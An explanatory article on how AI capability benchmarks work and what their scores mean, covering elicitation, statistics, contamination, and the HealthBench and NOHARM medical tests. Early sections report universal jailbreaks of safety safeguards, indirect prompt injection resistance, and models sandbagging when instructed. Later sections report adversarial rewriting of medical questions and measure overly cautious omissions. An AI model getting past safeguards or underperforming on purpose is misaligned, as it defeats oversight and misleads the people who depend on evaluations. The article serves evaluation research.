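# Benchmarks for specific AI capabilities, from medical advice to hacking and attacks on other models, and why they are tracked

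## What a capability benchmark measures and what it is used for

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Some benchmarks cover broad abilities such as reasoning, while task-specific ones cover one kind of work, such as answering a patient or breaking into a computer network. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and answer in text. Many now run as agents, using software tools to work through a long series of steps without a person directing each one. Developers, government institutes and academic groups run these tests mainly to learn when a system fails rarely enough for people to rely on it, and what a hostile user could already do with it.

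### The parts of a benchmark

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct, social scientists' term for a quantity that researchers have to infer from indicators such as test scores because they cannot measure it directly, as they can a person's height. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. Most problems with benchmarks arise in choosing a task to represent the phenomenon. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks,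 and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what their makers claimed.

A score depends on more than the tasks and the metric. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what else a reader needs to know, including the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, its budget, who or what judges its output, and the standard of comparison. Software called the harness supplies the model's tools, memory and budget during a test. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, but they may also limit running time or the number of tries.

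How a benchmark is scored depends on the task. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the solver retrieves a hidden string (the flag), so a program can score it by comparing the submitted string with the correct one. A free-text medical answer can't be checked this way, so physicians may write a rubric, a checklist of criteria that add or subtract points, and a second AI model (the grader model) applies it.

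A baseline is the result of a comparison group on the same tasks, and a percentage is hard to interpret without one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It reports that people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's private set of biology questions, so a model that answers half of them correctly outperforms the experts. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people.

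A larger token budget can raise scores substantially, but the effect varies by field. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, with a spread nearly as wide as the gain. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored with physicians' rubrics, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. They also used earlier data from 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. A low hacking score on a small budget may therefore be due more to the budget than to the model's ability.

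Better harnesses have similar effects. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks refining the instructions, tools and structure around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved harness, the model reached 25% success using about 13% of the tokens it needed with an unoptimised one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for a weaker one, and the best harness fixed about 83% of the errors the weaker model had made on puzzles about what other people believe. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI evaluation, argues that a capability claim that doesn't report the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

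### Ability, tendency and the released product

What a system can do differs from what it tends to do, for which the technical word is propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. They start from a standard model that psychologists developed for human examinees. The probability that a system of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

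P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. A propensity works differently, since a system can have too much of it as well as too little. For propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only inside a band. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% or $500 with a probability of 1%. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15), but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, even if both can do the sum. In their experiments, ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either did alone. One of the four tendencies they measured was readiness to answer on matters a system does not know, which has an obvious bearing on medical advice.

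*PropensityBench* criticises current safety tests for focusing on what a model can do and neglecting what it would do with a dangerous ability. This criticism applies most strongly to systems that act on their own. When the concern is a hostile user, the model's ability is what matters, because the user supplies the intention.

The product that a company releases is different again, because it has safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026), which reports the company's tests of the new models, shows Mythos 5 scoring far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect cybersecurity requests and the system then switches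 to the older model.

When a model only refuses a task, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to do it or just unwilling. To test whether Claude Opus 5 (2026) could run an online influence campaign by itself, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse. That version fell well short of the necessary ability, while the fully trained model kept refusing.

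Testers also switch safeguards off because attackers get round them. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested by the time of its report. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had become more work. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to get biological misuse requests past one system and more than seven hours to get them past another released six months later. Testers can run a model without safeguards to learn what an attacker would gain by breaking them, and with safeguards to learn how much effort that takes.

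### One score, two readings

A hospital considering an AI system for its patients wants to know how often the system fails, while a network defender wants to know whether an attacker can get a system to succeed even once. Both can start from the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

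A medical system that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 patients without an error. For an attacker, a much lower success rate can be enough. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, one model's attack on a simulated network worked in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of getting in at least once.

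Small failure rates add up when a model is attacked repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of multi-turn jailbreaks in which a model facing n attackers counts as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks. The card also reports resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A model would have about a 2% chance of resisting all of 100 independent attempts at the lower rate, and about an 81% chance at the higher one.

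All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose a model always solves three of ten hacking tasks and never solves the other seven. Its success rate per attempt is 30%, but after ten tries at every task it has still solved only three. Medical errors can also cluster, for instance around one rare disease, so that most clinics see none and one sees several. Clustering raises the chance of no errors in 100 patients above 37% and lowers the chance of a successful attack below 97%.

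Learning between attempts has the opposite effect. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, repeated attempts added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, compared with 9 points without that feedback. On three of their other four sets, the feedback made no significant difference. An intruder usually gets such feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, while a patient often cannot tell whether advice was sound.

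Because of this dependence, a single average hides too much. McFadyen and colleagues separate which tasks a model can reach from how reliably it solves them. A model can reach a task if it solves it in at least two of five runs, and its reliability is the share of runs in which it solves the tasks it can reach. Newer models improved on both measures in the capture-the-flag challenges. On HealthBench, they reached somewhat more tasks but showed no clear gain in reliability.

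Scores also depend on which answer is counted. The main analysis credited the best answer a model submitted in a run. This suits a study of attacks, where one success is enough, but a patient gets one answer and cannot pick the best of several. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most sets, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

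For a medical system, the dangerous measurement error is therefore to overrate it, because patients then encounter failures that the test missed. Underrating it also does harm, since people go without useful help, but the hospital can test again before anyone relies on the system. For a system that can carry out attacks, the dangerous error is to underrate it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of such testing, describes how developers compare results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add protections or limit release. If the test uses a weak harness or a small budget, a model can score below a threshold that it would pass when used by a determined attacker with more time and money.

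For that reason researchers treat a hacking score, when the flags were captured by genuine attacks, as a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, since it often cannot retrain them, does not give them the largest possible budgets and does not always build a special harness. The institute also found that some models underperform on purpose when a tester instructs them to, but it had detected no case of a model doing so spontaneously in a test.

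A benchmark score sets a floor on a model's ability under test conditions, but it does not predict harm. A real target may have defenders and monitoring that a test puzzle lacks, and an attacker may already have the skill that the model supplies. For these reasons, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous abilities should establish how a model's performance changes a credible threat. This requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. A benchmark score alone cannot provide that measure.

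### How many cases are enough

Any score from a limited number of cases is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a score p on n independent cases, the interval runs from roughly p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 90% has an interval from about 84% to 96% on 100 cases, and from 88% to 92% on 1,000 cases. A two-point lead on 100 questions is therefore not enough reason to prefer one medical system to another. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

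Running a model on the same task repeatedly gives a better estimate of its success on that task, but not of its success on tasks outside the set. The UK AI Security Institute usually runs each task ten times per model, so it first calculates a success rate for each task and then the standard error across tasks. This avoids counting ten runs of one task as ten different tasks.

The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero when a test finds no errors, so statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true error rate is p, the probability of n error-free cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately 3/n when p is small. After 100 error-free cases, the error rate could still be 3%, and a hospital that wants to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000 error-free cases. A single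 error among those 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

Even 3,000 cases without an error support the bound only if they resemble the patients the system will be used for and the grader catches every error. If the grader misses half the errors, the bound doubles. When a test does find errors, the error rate may not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI warns of this for some of its safety tests, which it built from cases that earlier models handled badly. Some medical tests count severe errors separately from the average score. An error is severe if experts judge that the action recommended or left out could seriously harm a patient. Severe errors are rarer than errors in general, so counting them reliably takes more cases.

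Small samples are even less reassuring when testing whether a model can carry out an attack. If a model fails in all ten attempts, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made ten further attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot carry out an attack, even if the tester used the best harness.

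### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from its GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. Someone who tracks hacking ability can learn little from a saturated test except that its tasks are now within reach. But for a hospital, differences near the top of the scale matter most, since a system with 99.9% correct answers makes a tenth as many errors as one with 99%. Telling those two systems apart requires a great many cases and an answer key with fewer mistakes than the systems make.

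Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, and conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores. Contamination can be accidental, because public questions spread across the internet, where developers collect text. Developers can also fit their methods to a popular benchmark without ever training on its questions. As a remedy, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep some items secret and add a canary string, a distinctive marker that helps developers find the test in their data and remove it.

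In medicine, contamination is dangerous because it makes a system look more reliable than it will be with new patients. In hacking, it weakens the case for treating a score as the minimum a model can do, because a model that remembers the solution to a puzzle has not shown that it can break into anything else. Testers can check how much a leak matters. When Anthropic found leaks in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), it extended its blacklist and reran the affected problems without the leaks, and 8 of the 11 answers remained correct.

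## HealthBench and the grading of medical answers by checklist

The best-known test of medical knowledge in language models is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which candidates pass with a score of about 60%. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* that Google's medical models and OpenAI's recent ones all exceed 90% on MedQA, and that researchers widely regard it as saturated. MedQA also covers a narrow part of medical work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) argues that near-perfect examination scores poorly reflect clinical practice, which includes writing notes and explaining things to patients as well as choosing a diagnosis.

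### Right answers by shortcuts

A high examination score would still be useful if it showed that the model had understood the case. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in the preprint *The Illusion of Readiness*, using questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The preprint covers six models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-VL2. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and developers had replaced most of them by the time the journal version appeared.

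The researchers first removed the images. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%, so the text alone was enough to answer most of them. They then selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them.

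A further test suggests that the extra correct answers came from clues in the original set of options. The researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones taken from other questions. When GPT-5 could see the image, its score rose from 66% to 91%, as expected with an easier question. Without the image, its score fell from 38% to 20%, exactly what random guessing would give. Either the model remembered the question from its training data, or the wrong options made the right one easier to guess.

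In 40 questions, Gu and colleagues also swapped the image for one that fitted a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, although they concede that the new images may have been harder to read. When an essential image was missing, GPT-4o, unlike the other models, usually declined to answer, so it scored 3.4%, far below chance. A physician without the X-ray should also decline, but a multiple-choice test marks a refusal as wrong.

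These results do not show that the models of late 2026 take the same shortcuts. But the questions are flawed whichever model answers them, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

Pan and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly and let an attacking AI system alter them over up to five rounds of conversation. The attacker could add misleading suggestions, irrelevant stories or measurements impossible in a living patient. The median model ended up wrong on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and o4-mini, the most resistant, on 69%. Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on static benchmarks may reflect memorisation. The experiment is better evidence that the models were easy to mislead, since someone who knows the right answer can also be talked out of it. The attacker also kept trying until the model failed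 or the rounds ran out, so 94% is not the failure rate ordinary patients would encounter.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models on conversations instead of exam questions. The company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The set contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a clinician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, an AI system generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* counts 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

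Each conversation ends with a message that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and the rubrics together contain 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. A criterion might give points for sending the patient to an emergency department, or take points away for prescribing antibiotics that the patient should not have. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and how well the model follows instructions. A grader model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score for one answer is

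score = (points for all criteria met, penalties included) / (all positive points available).

Suppose a rubric offers 25 positive points and deducts 8 for a piece of dangerous advice. An answer that meets every positive criterion but also gives that advice scores (25 − 8)/25, or 68%. An answer that earns only 2 positive points and gives that advice scores (2 − 8)/25, or −24%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

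An answer to the same question that says nothing dangerous but omits enough to earn only 17 of the 25 points also scores 68%. A HealthBench score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that a model gave wrong answers to 32% of patients. A higher average also doesn't guarantee a safer model. A system that answers perfectly 95 times in 100 and gives the dangerous 68% answer the other five times averages 98.4%, while one that never says anything dangerous but always omits a tenth of the useful points scores 90%. Measuring how often a model endangers patients requires counting severe errors separately.

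When OpenAI published the benchmark, its o3 model scored 60%, compared with 32% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. xAI's Grok 3 scored 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 52%. OpenAI also released a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, and another that uses only the criteria physicians had validated most thoroughly.

### The worst of several answers

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. An average over one answer per question cannot show how much the quality of those answers varies, so OpenAI added a measure of worst-case reliability to HealthBench. The tester collects several answers to each question, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all questions. The result falls as the tester collects more answers per question, and a steep fall means that the model's quality is erratic.

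Suppose the system that gave the dangerous answer 5% of the time does so at random on every question. The chance of at least one dangerous answer among 16 answers to one question is then 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The average of the lowest scores is about 82%, compared with an ordinary average of 98.4%. If the same system instead failed every time on 5% of the questions and never on the rest, both figures would be 98.4%. The measure thus detects inconsistency on a given question, but not a failure that occurs every time. The Decoder reports that newer OpenAI models did much better on this measure, and that the company acknowledged more work was needed.

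What the user says can also make answers worse. Pan and colleagues extended their attacks to 192 HealthBench conversations and the six models that had scored best on them. The attacking system chose a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the question to make the model fail it, succeeding in 76% of cases on average. Real patients do not know the rubric and are not trying to make the model fail, but they do mention irrelevant details and wrong theories, which may lead a model that scores well on clear questions to do worse.

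### HealthBench Professional

By the autumn of 2026 HealthBench had lost much of its ability to rank models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project that audits medical benchmarks, started from 388 candidates and reran eight of them on the same eight models. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the models' scores were close to the ceiling, and HealthBench because their scores were too similar. Models can get similar scores well below full marks if the remaining points depend on matters where the rubric, the grader and a sensible answer disagree. This explanation would also fit the finding of McFadyen and colleagues that a far larger token budget barely raised HealthBench scores.

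InclusionMed kept the successor to HealthBench that OpenAI released in April 2026. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around what clinicians ask ChatGPT to do at work. It covers consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three worked on each rubric over three phases of review.

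OpenAI picked the 525 cases from a pool of 15,079 and made conversations that its own recent models handled poorly about 3.5 times as common as they were in the pool. In about a third of the cases, physicians were deliberately looking for the model's weaknesses. This selection leaves room for future models to improve, but a score on the test understates how well a model would do on clinicians' routine requests.

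HealthBench Professional also adjusts each score for the length of the answer before averaging. A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so without the adjustment a model could gain points by listing everything that might be relevant, which a busy clinician would not want.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the results at release. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot that can search medical literature, and 48.1 by itself. Physicians working in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1.

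Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. If scores on single cases have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible for a test of this kind, the 95% interval around an average of 525 cases is about 3 points either way. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could then easily be due to chance, but the lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is too large for that.

GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher with the clinical product than without it, a larger difference than the one between GPT-5.4 and the physicians. Better search and instructions may explain the difference, but The Decoder points out that the way OpenAI built the benchmark may also have contributed. Adding medical tools to a model does not always help this much. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude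 Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks.

OpenAI also reported that, before launch, physicians tried the same product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. A system can score 99.6% on this measure and only 59.0 on HealthBench Professional because the two measure different things. The benchmark uses hard cases and deducts for everything an answer leaves out, while the physicians' rating only separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The remaining 0.4% comes to about 28 conversations, and the percentage does not show how serious their problems were.

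### Newer models and uneven scores

InclusionMed ran newer models on HealthBench Professional, scoring each case eight times per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a clinical product built around it, scored above 61 in all five of the project's clinical workflow categories. That is higher than the overall 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians in April, although the two tests may have used different settings.

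The breakdown by type of expertise shows how much an overall score can hide. The table gives results for five of the top ten models in InclusionMed's overall index.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Medical calculation | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
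| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 21.0 |

All ten models scored highest on communication with patients, and all scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. This makes it harder to judge an answer by reading it, because the models are better at explaining than at calculating a dose or choosing a therapy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored close to Gemini 4 Argon on clinical decisions but 30 points lower on safety and ethics. In psychiatry, DeepSeek scored 30.0, compared with 70.2 for GPT-6 Astra. A clinic that chose a model by its overall score could miss differences this large in its own specialty.

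### Objections to the method

OpenAI designed both benchmarks, selected the cases and sells the products that scored highest. This could give its models an advantage even without cheating, because the company's idea of a good answer shapes both the grading criteria and the models' training. OpenAI replies that the benchmark and its data are open to inspection, and that its models also lead on outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM. The selection of cases also worked against the company, since it favoured conversations that had been hard for OpenAI's models but might not be for other companies' models.

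InclusionMed's results partly support both sides. When outsiders ran HealthBench Professional, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, took the top two places in all six specialties that the project names. Across five benchmarks, only one of which came from OpenAI, the same models ranked fourth and fifth, behind one model from Google and two from Anthropic. Three of the other four benchmarks test a different skill, whether an agent can complete work in medical records, research software or health administration, so the lower ranking does not prove bias. GPT-6 Astra still ranked first on reasoning. Half of that score comes from diagnostic cases that InclusionMed keeps private, but the other half comes from HealthBench Professional itself. OpenAI's lead on its own test therefore looks real, but buyers cannot assume that it extends to other kinds of medical work.

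Openness also makes contamination more likely, and a model that has seen the published rubrics knows what to include.

Using an AI model as the grader raises a separate doubt. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades on HealthBench matched physicians' judgements about as often as physicians agreed with one another. The design also simplifies the grader's task, because it only has to judge whether an answer meets a specific criterion, such as advising an emergency visit, and not whether the answer is good medicine. But a grader that agrees with physicians on average could still have a consistent bias, for example towards the phrasing of GPT-4.1's own family of models, and averaging over thousands of conversations does not remove such a bias as it removes random mistakes. The grader also applies only the listed criteria, so an answer loses no points for a dangerous error that the physicians did not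 foresee.

The comparison with physicians is the weakest part of the evidence. Physicians do not normally write chat replies to medical questions, which OpenAI named as a limitation of the original HealthBench. A physician who answers a colleague in two correct sentences loses all the points for context and completeness that a longer reply would have earned. On HealthBench in September 2024, physicians who wrote without help scored lowest, but those who edited answers from the models of that time improved them, so they evidently knew things that were missing from the models' answers.

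HealthBench Professional answers part of this objection. Its tasks are ones that clinicians actually give to a chatbot, and its scoring adjusts for length. Its physicians had every opportunity to look things up, so lack of time does not explain their score of 43.7, but unfamiliarity with the format might. Physicians have not practised on rubrics like these, whereas a developer can train a model on thousands of them. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT for Clinicians writes fuller replies to hard written questions than specialists do. To find out whether its medical judgement is also better, researchers could ask other physicians to compare the two sets of replies without a rubric or knowledge of who wrote which.

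## NOHARM and the counting of dangerous medical errors

HealthBench averages its scores, so one dangerous piece of advice can go unnoticed among many helpful ones. NOHARM, short for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine, counts how often an AI system's advice could seriously harm a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025 and thoroughly revised it in July 2026. Many of them work at Stanford or Harvard, and the project belongs to ARISE, a network of clinicians and researchers that runs trials of medical AI.

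### From a doctor's question to a list of actions

The cases are electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies from the medical record without seeing the patient. Wu and colleagues began with 16,399 of these from Stanford Health Care. They dropped older requests and those without a specialist's reply, which left 4,356. Three physicians sampled these and found 149 with enough detail and clinical significance. Specialists then reviewed the 149 and excluded any case that even one reviewer rejected. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. The team changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect patients' identities, but kept much of the distracting detail and many of the gaps in context found in real requests.

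The researchers listed what a doctor might do in each case by asking eight language models for both good and bad recommendations. The models produced 17,278 recommendations, and a physician merged them with AI help into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. An action might be a blood test, a drug at a particular dose or a referral to the emergency department. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

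The scale runs from 1 to 9 and rates whether an action's expected benefit to the patient outweighs its expected harm. A doctor should recommend an action rated 7 or higher and should not recommend one rated 3 or lower. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the action's value is uncertain. Leaving out an action rated 9 or taking one rated 1 could cause severe harm. The potential harm from a mistake is moderate for actions rated 8 or 2 and mild for those rated 7 or 3. Failing to recommend something the patient needs is an error of omission, and recommending something the patient would be better off without is an error of commission.

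An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe. If they disagree, it gets a lower grade. This keeps a single rater from inflating the count, but it also leaves out some errors that two of the three considered severe. The raters rarely disagreed. For actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, their three ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time.

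### Scoring one case

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified case of a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. The patient needs a urine test, a standard antibiotic such as nitrofurantoin for five days, and advice about which symptoms should prompt a return visit. Opioids for the pain, advanced imaging and a trip to the emergency department would do more harm than good.

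In the July version, a mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Suppose the experts rated the antibiotic 9, the urine test 8, the advice about symptoms 7 and the opioids 2. The three needed actions then weigh 24 + 8 + 1 = 33. An answer that recommends the test, the antibiotic and opioids, but forgets the advice, covers 32 of those 33 points. This share, 97%, is its recall. Its recommendations weigh 40 points altogether, of which the experts approved 32, so its precision is 80%. The benchmark combines the two as

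F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 88%.

A second answer recommends the test and the advice but no antibiotic. Everything in it is correct, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 9/33, or 27%, and its F1 would be 43%. Because omitting the antibiotic is a severe error, another rule sets the score for the whole case to zero. This rule and a penalty for long answers change the scores but barely affect the models' ranking.

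Two of Google's Gemini models grade the answers. The first picks out the actions in an answer and matches them to the list, and the second corrects the first one's mistakes. On 1,410 labels that physicians also assigned, the models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another (0.80 compared with 0.78 on kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance). Using an Anthropic model for the second step made little difference.

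As on HealthBench, the graders only check answers against what physicians have already decided. This is a sensible division of labour. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of AI judges for medical answers, cites earlier work in which different models hardly agreed when they had to give absolute scores.

### Why caution can be dangerous

The December version gave each system's advice three scores. Completeness measures how many of the beneficial actions the system recommends, and Restraint measures how well it avoids actions of doubtful value. Safety measures how well it avoids harm, both from what it recommends and from what it leaves out.

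A system can improve one of these scores at the expense of another. If it recommended every action on the list for the urinary infection, its Completeness would be perfect, but the patient would get opioids and a needless scan. If it recommended nothing, its Restraint would be perfect, but the infection would go untreated. If it dropped only the recommendations it was unsure of, its Restraint would improve and its Completeness would fall. Its Safety could rise if it dropped the opioids, or fall if it dropped the antibiotic.

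The July version describes the same conflict in terms of precision and recall. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, so they were more likely to leave out something useful than to recommend something wrong. A developer who responds to safety worries by making such a model say less could therefore make it more dangerous. Instructions that encouraged complete answers improved the general-purpose models' scores.

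### How often the advice was dangerous

The December version tested 31 systems, and the worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases. The paper also expressed such rates as a number needed to harm, the average number of cases per case with a severe error:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share of cases with a severe error).

This number ranged from 4.5 (22% of cases) for the worst system to 11.5 (9%) for the best. A system that recommended nothing for every case would have scored 3.5 (29%).

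In drug trials, the number needed to harm usually compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. NOHARM's version doesn't subtract a baseline rate of harm, so it sounds more alarming than the same term would in a trial. Even the worst system reduced the share of cases with potential for severe harm by about 6 percentage points compared with recommending nothing, and the best reduced it by about 20.

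A later revision covered 28 models and put the worst at 22.6%. The July 2026 version focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools, which are products for doctors that look up medical literature before answering.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the main analysis | 31 | 24 |
| Cases with a severe error, best system | 9% | 2.9% |
| Cases with a severe error, worst system | 22.2% | 24.6% |
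| Cases with a severe error, recommending nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | over 80% |

The two columns use different scales. The error rate for recommending nothing rose from 29% to 37%, even though that behaviour is the same in both years and the numbers of cases, actions and ratings did not change. The most likely reason is that the researchers changed how they score answers. The worst systems of 2026 are therefore not necessarily worse than those of 2025, and the best have probably improved by more than the difference between the raw figures.

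Someone who recommends nothing can make only errors of omission, so the 37% figure means that only about 37 of the 100 cases contain an action that is dangerous to leave out. If omissions made up 80% of the worst system's severe errors, it left out such an action in about 20 cases in 100, which is more than half of the cases where that was possible. The best system did so in at most one in thirteen of those 37 cases. A clinic with a larger share of high-stakes cases than the benchmark should expect more severe errors from the same system.

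The wording of a case also affected the advice. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not have affected the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history. The altered versions bring the benchmark to 1,100 tasks. Every model did worse on them, and weaker models lost proportionally more.

### General ability as a guide to safety

In the December version, performance on NOHARM correlated with scores on two broader benchmarks at 0.61 to 0.64, so the broader scores accounted for only about 40% of the differences between systems on NOHARM. Hospitals would therefore still need a separate benchmark to tell which models make fewer dangerous errors.

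The July version compares NOHARM with six other benchmarks and finds that they separate strong models from weak ones but barely predict severe errors among the stronger half. This is partly because a correlation shrinks when the models compared are all similar. Hospitals still have to choose among these similar models, since few would consider one from the weaker half. Wu and colleagues also found that models had improved only modestly on NOHARM while they saturated MedQA, the set of exam questions.

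### Clinical tools and their advertising

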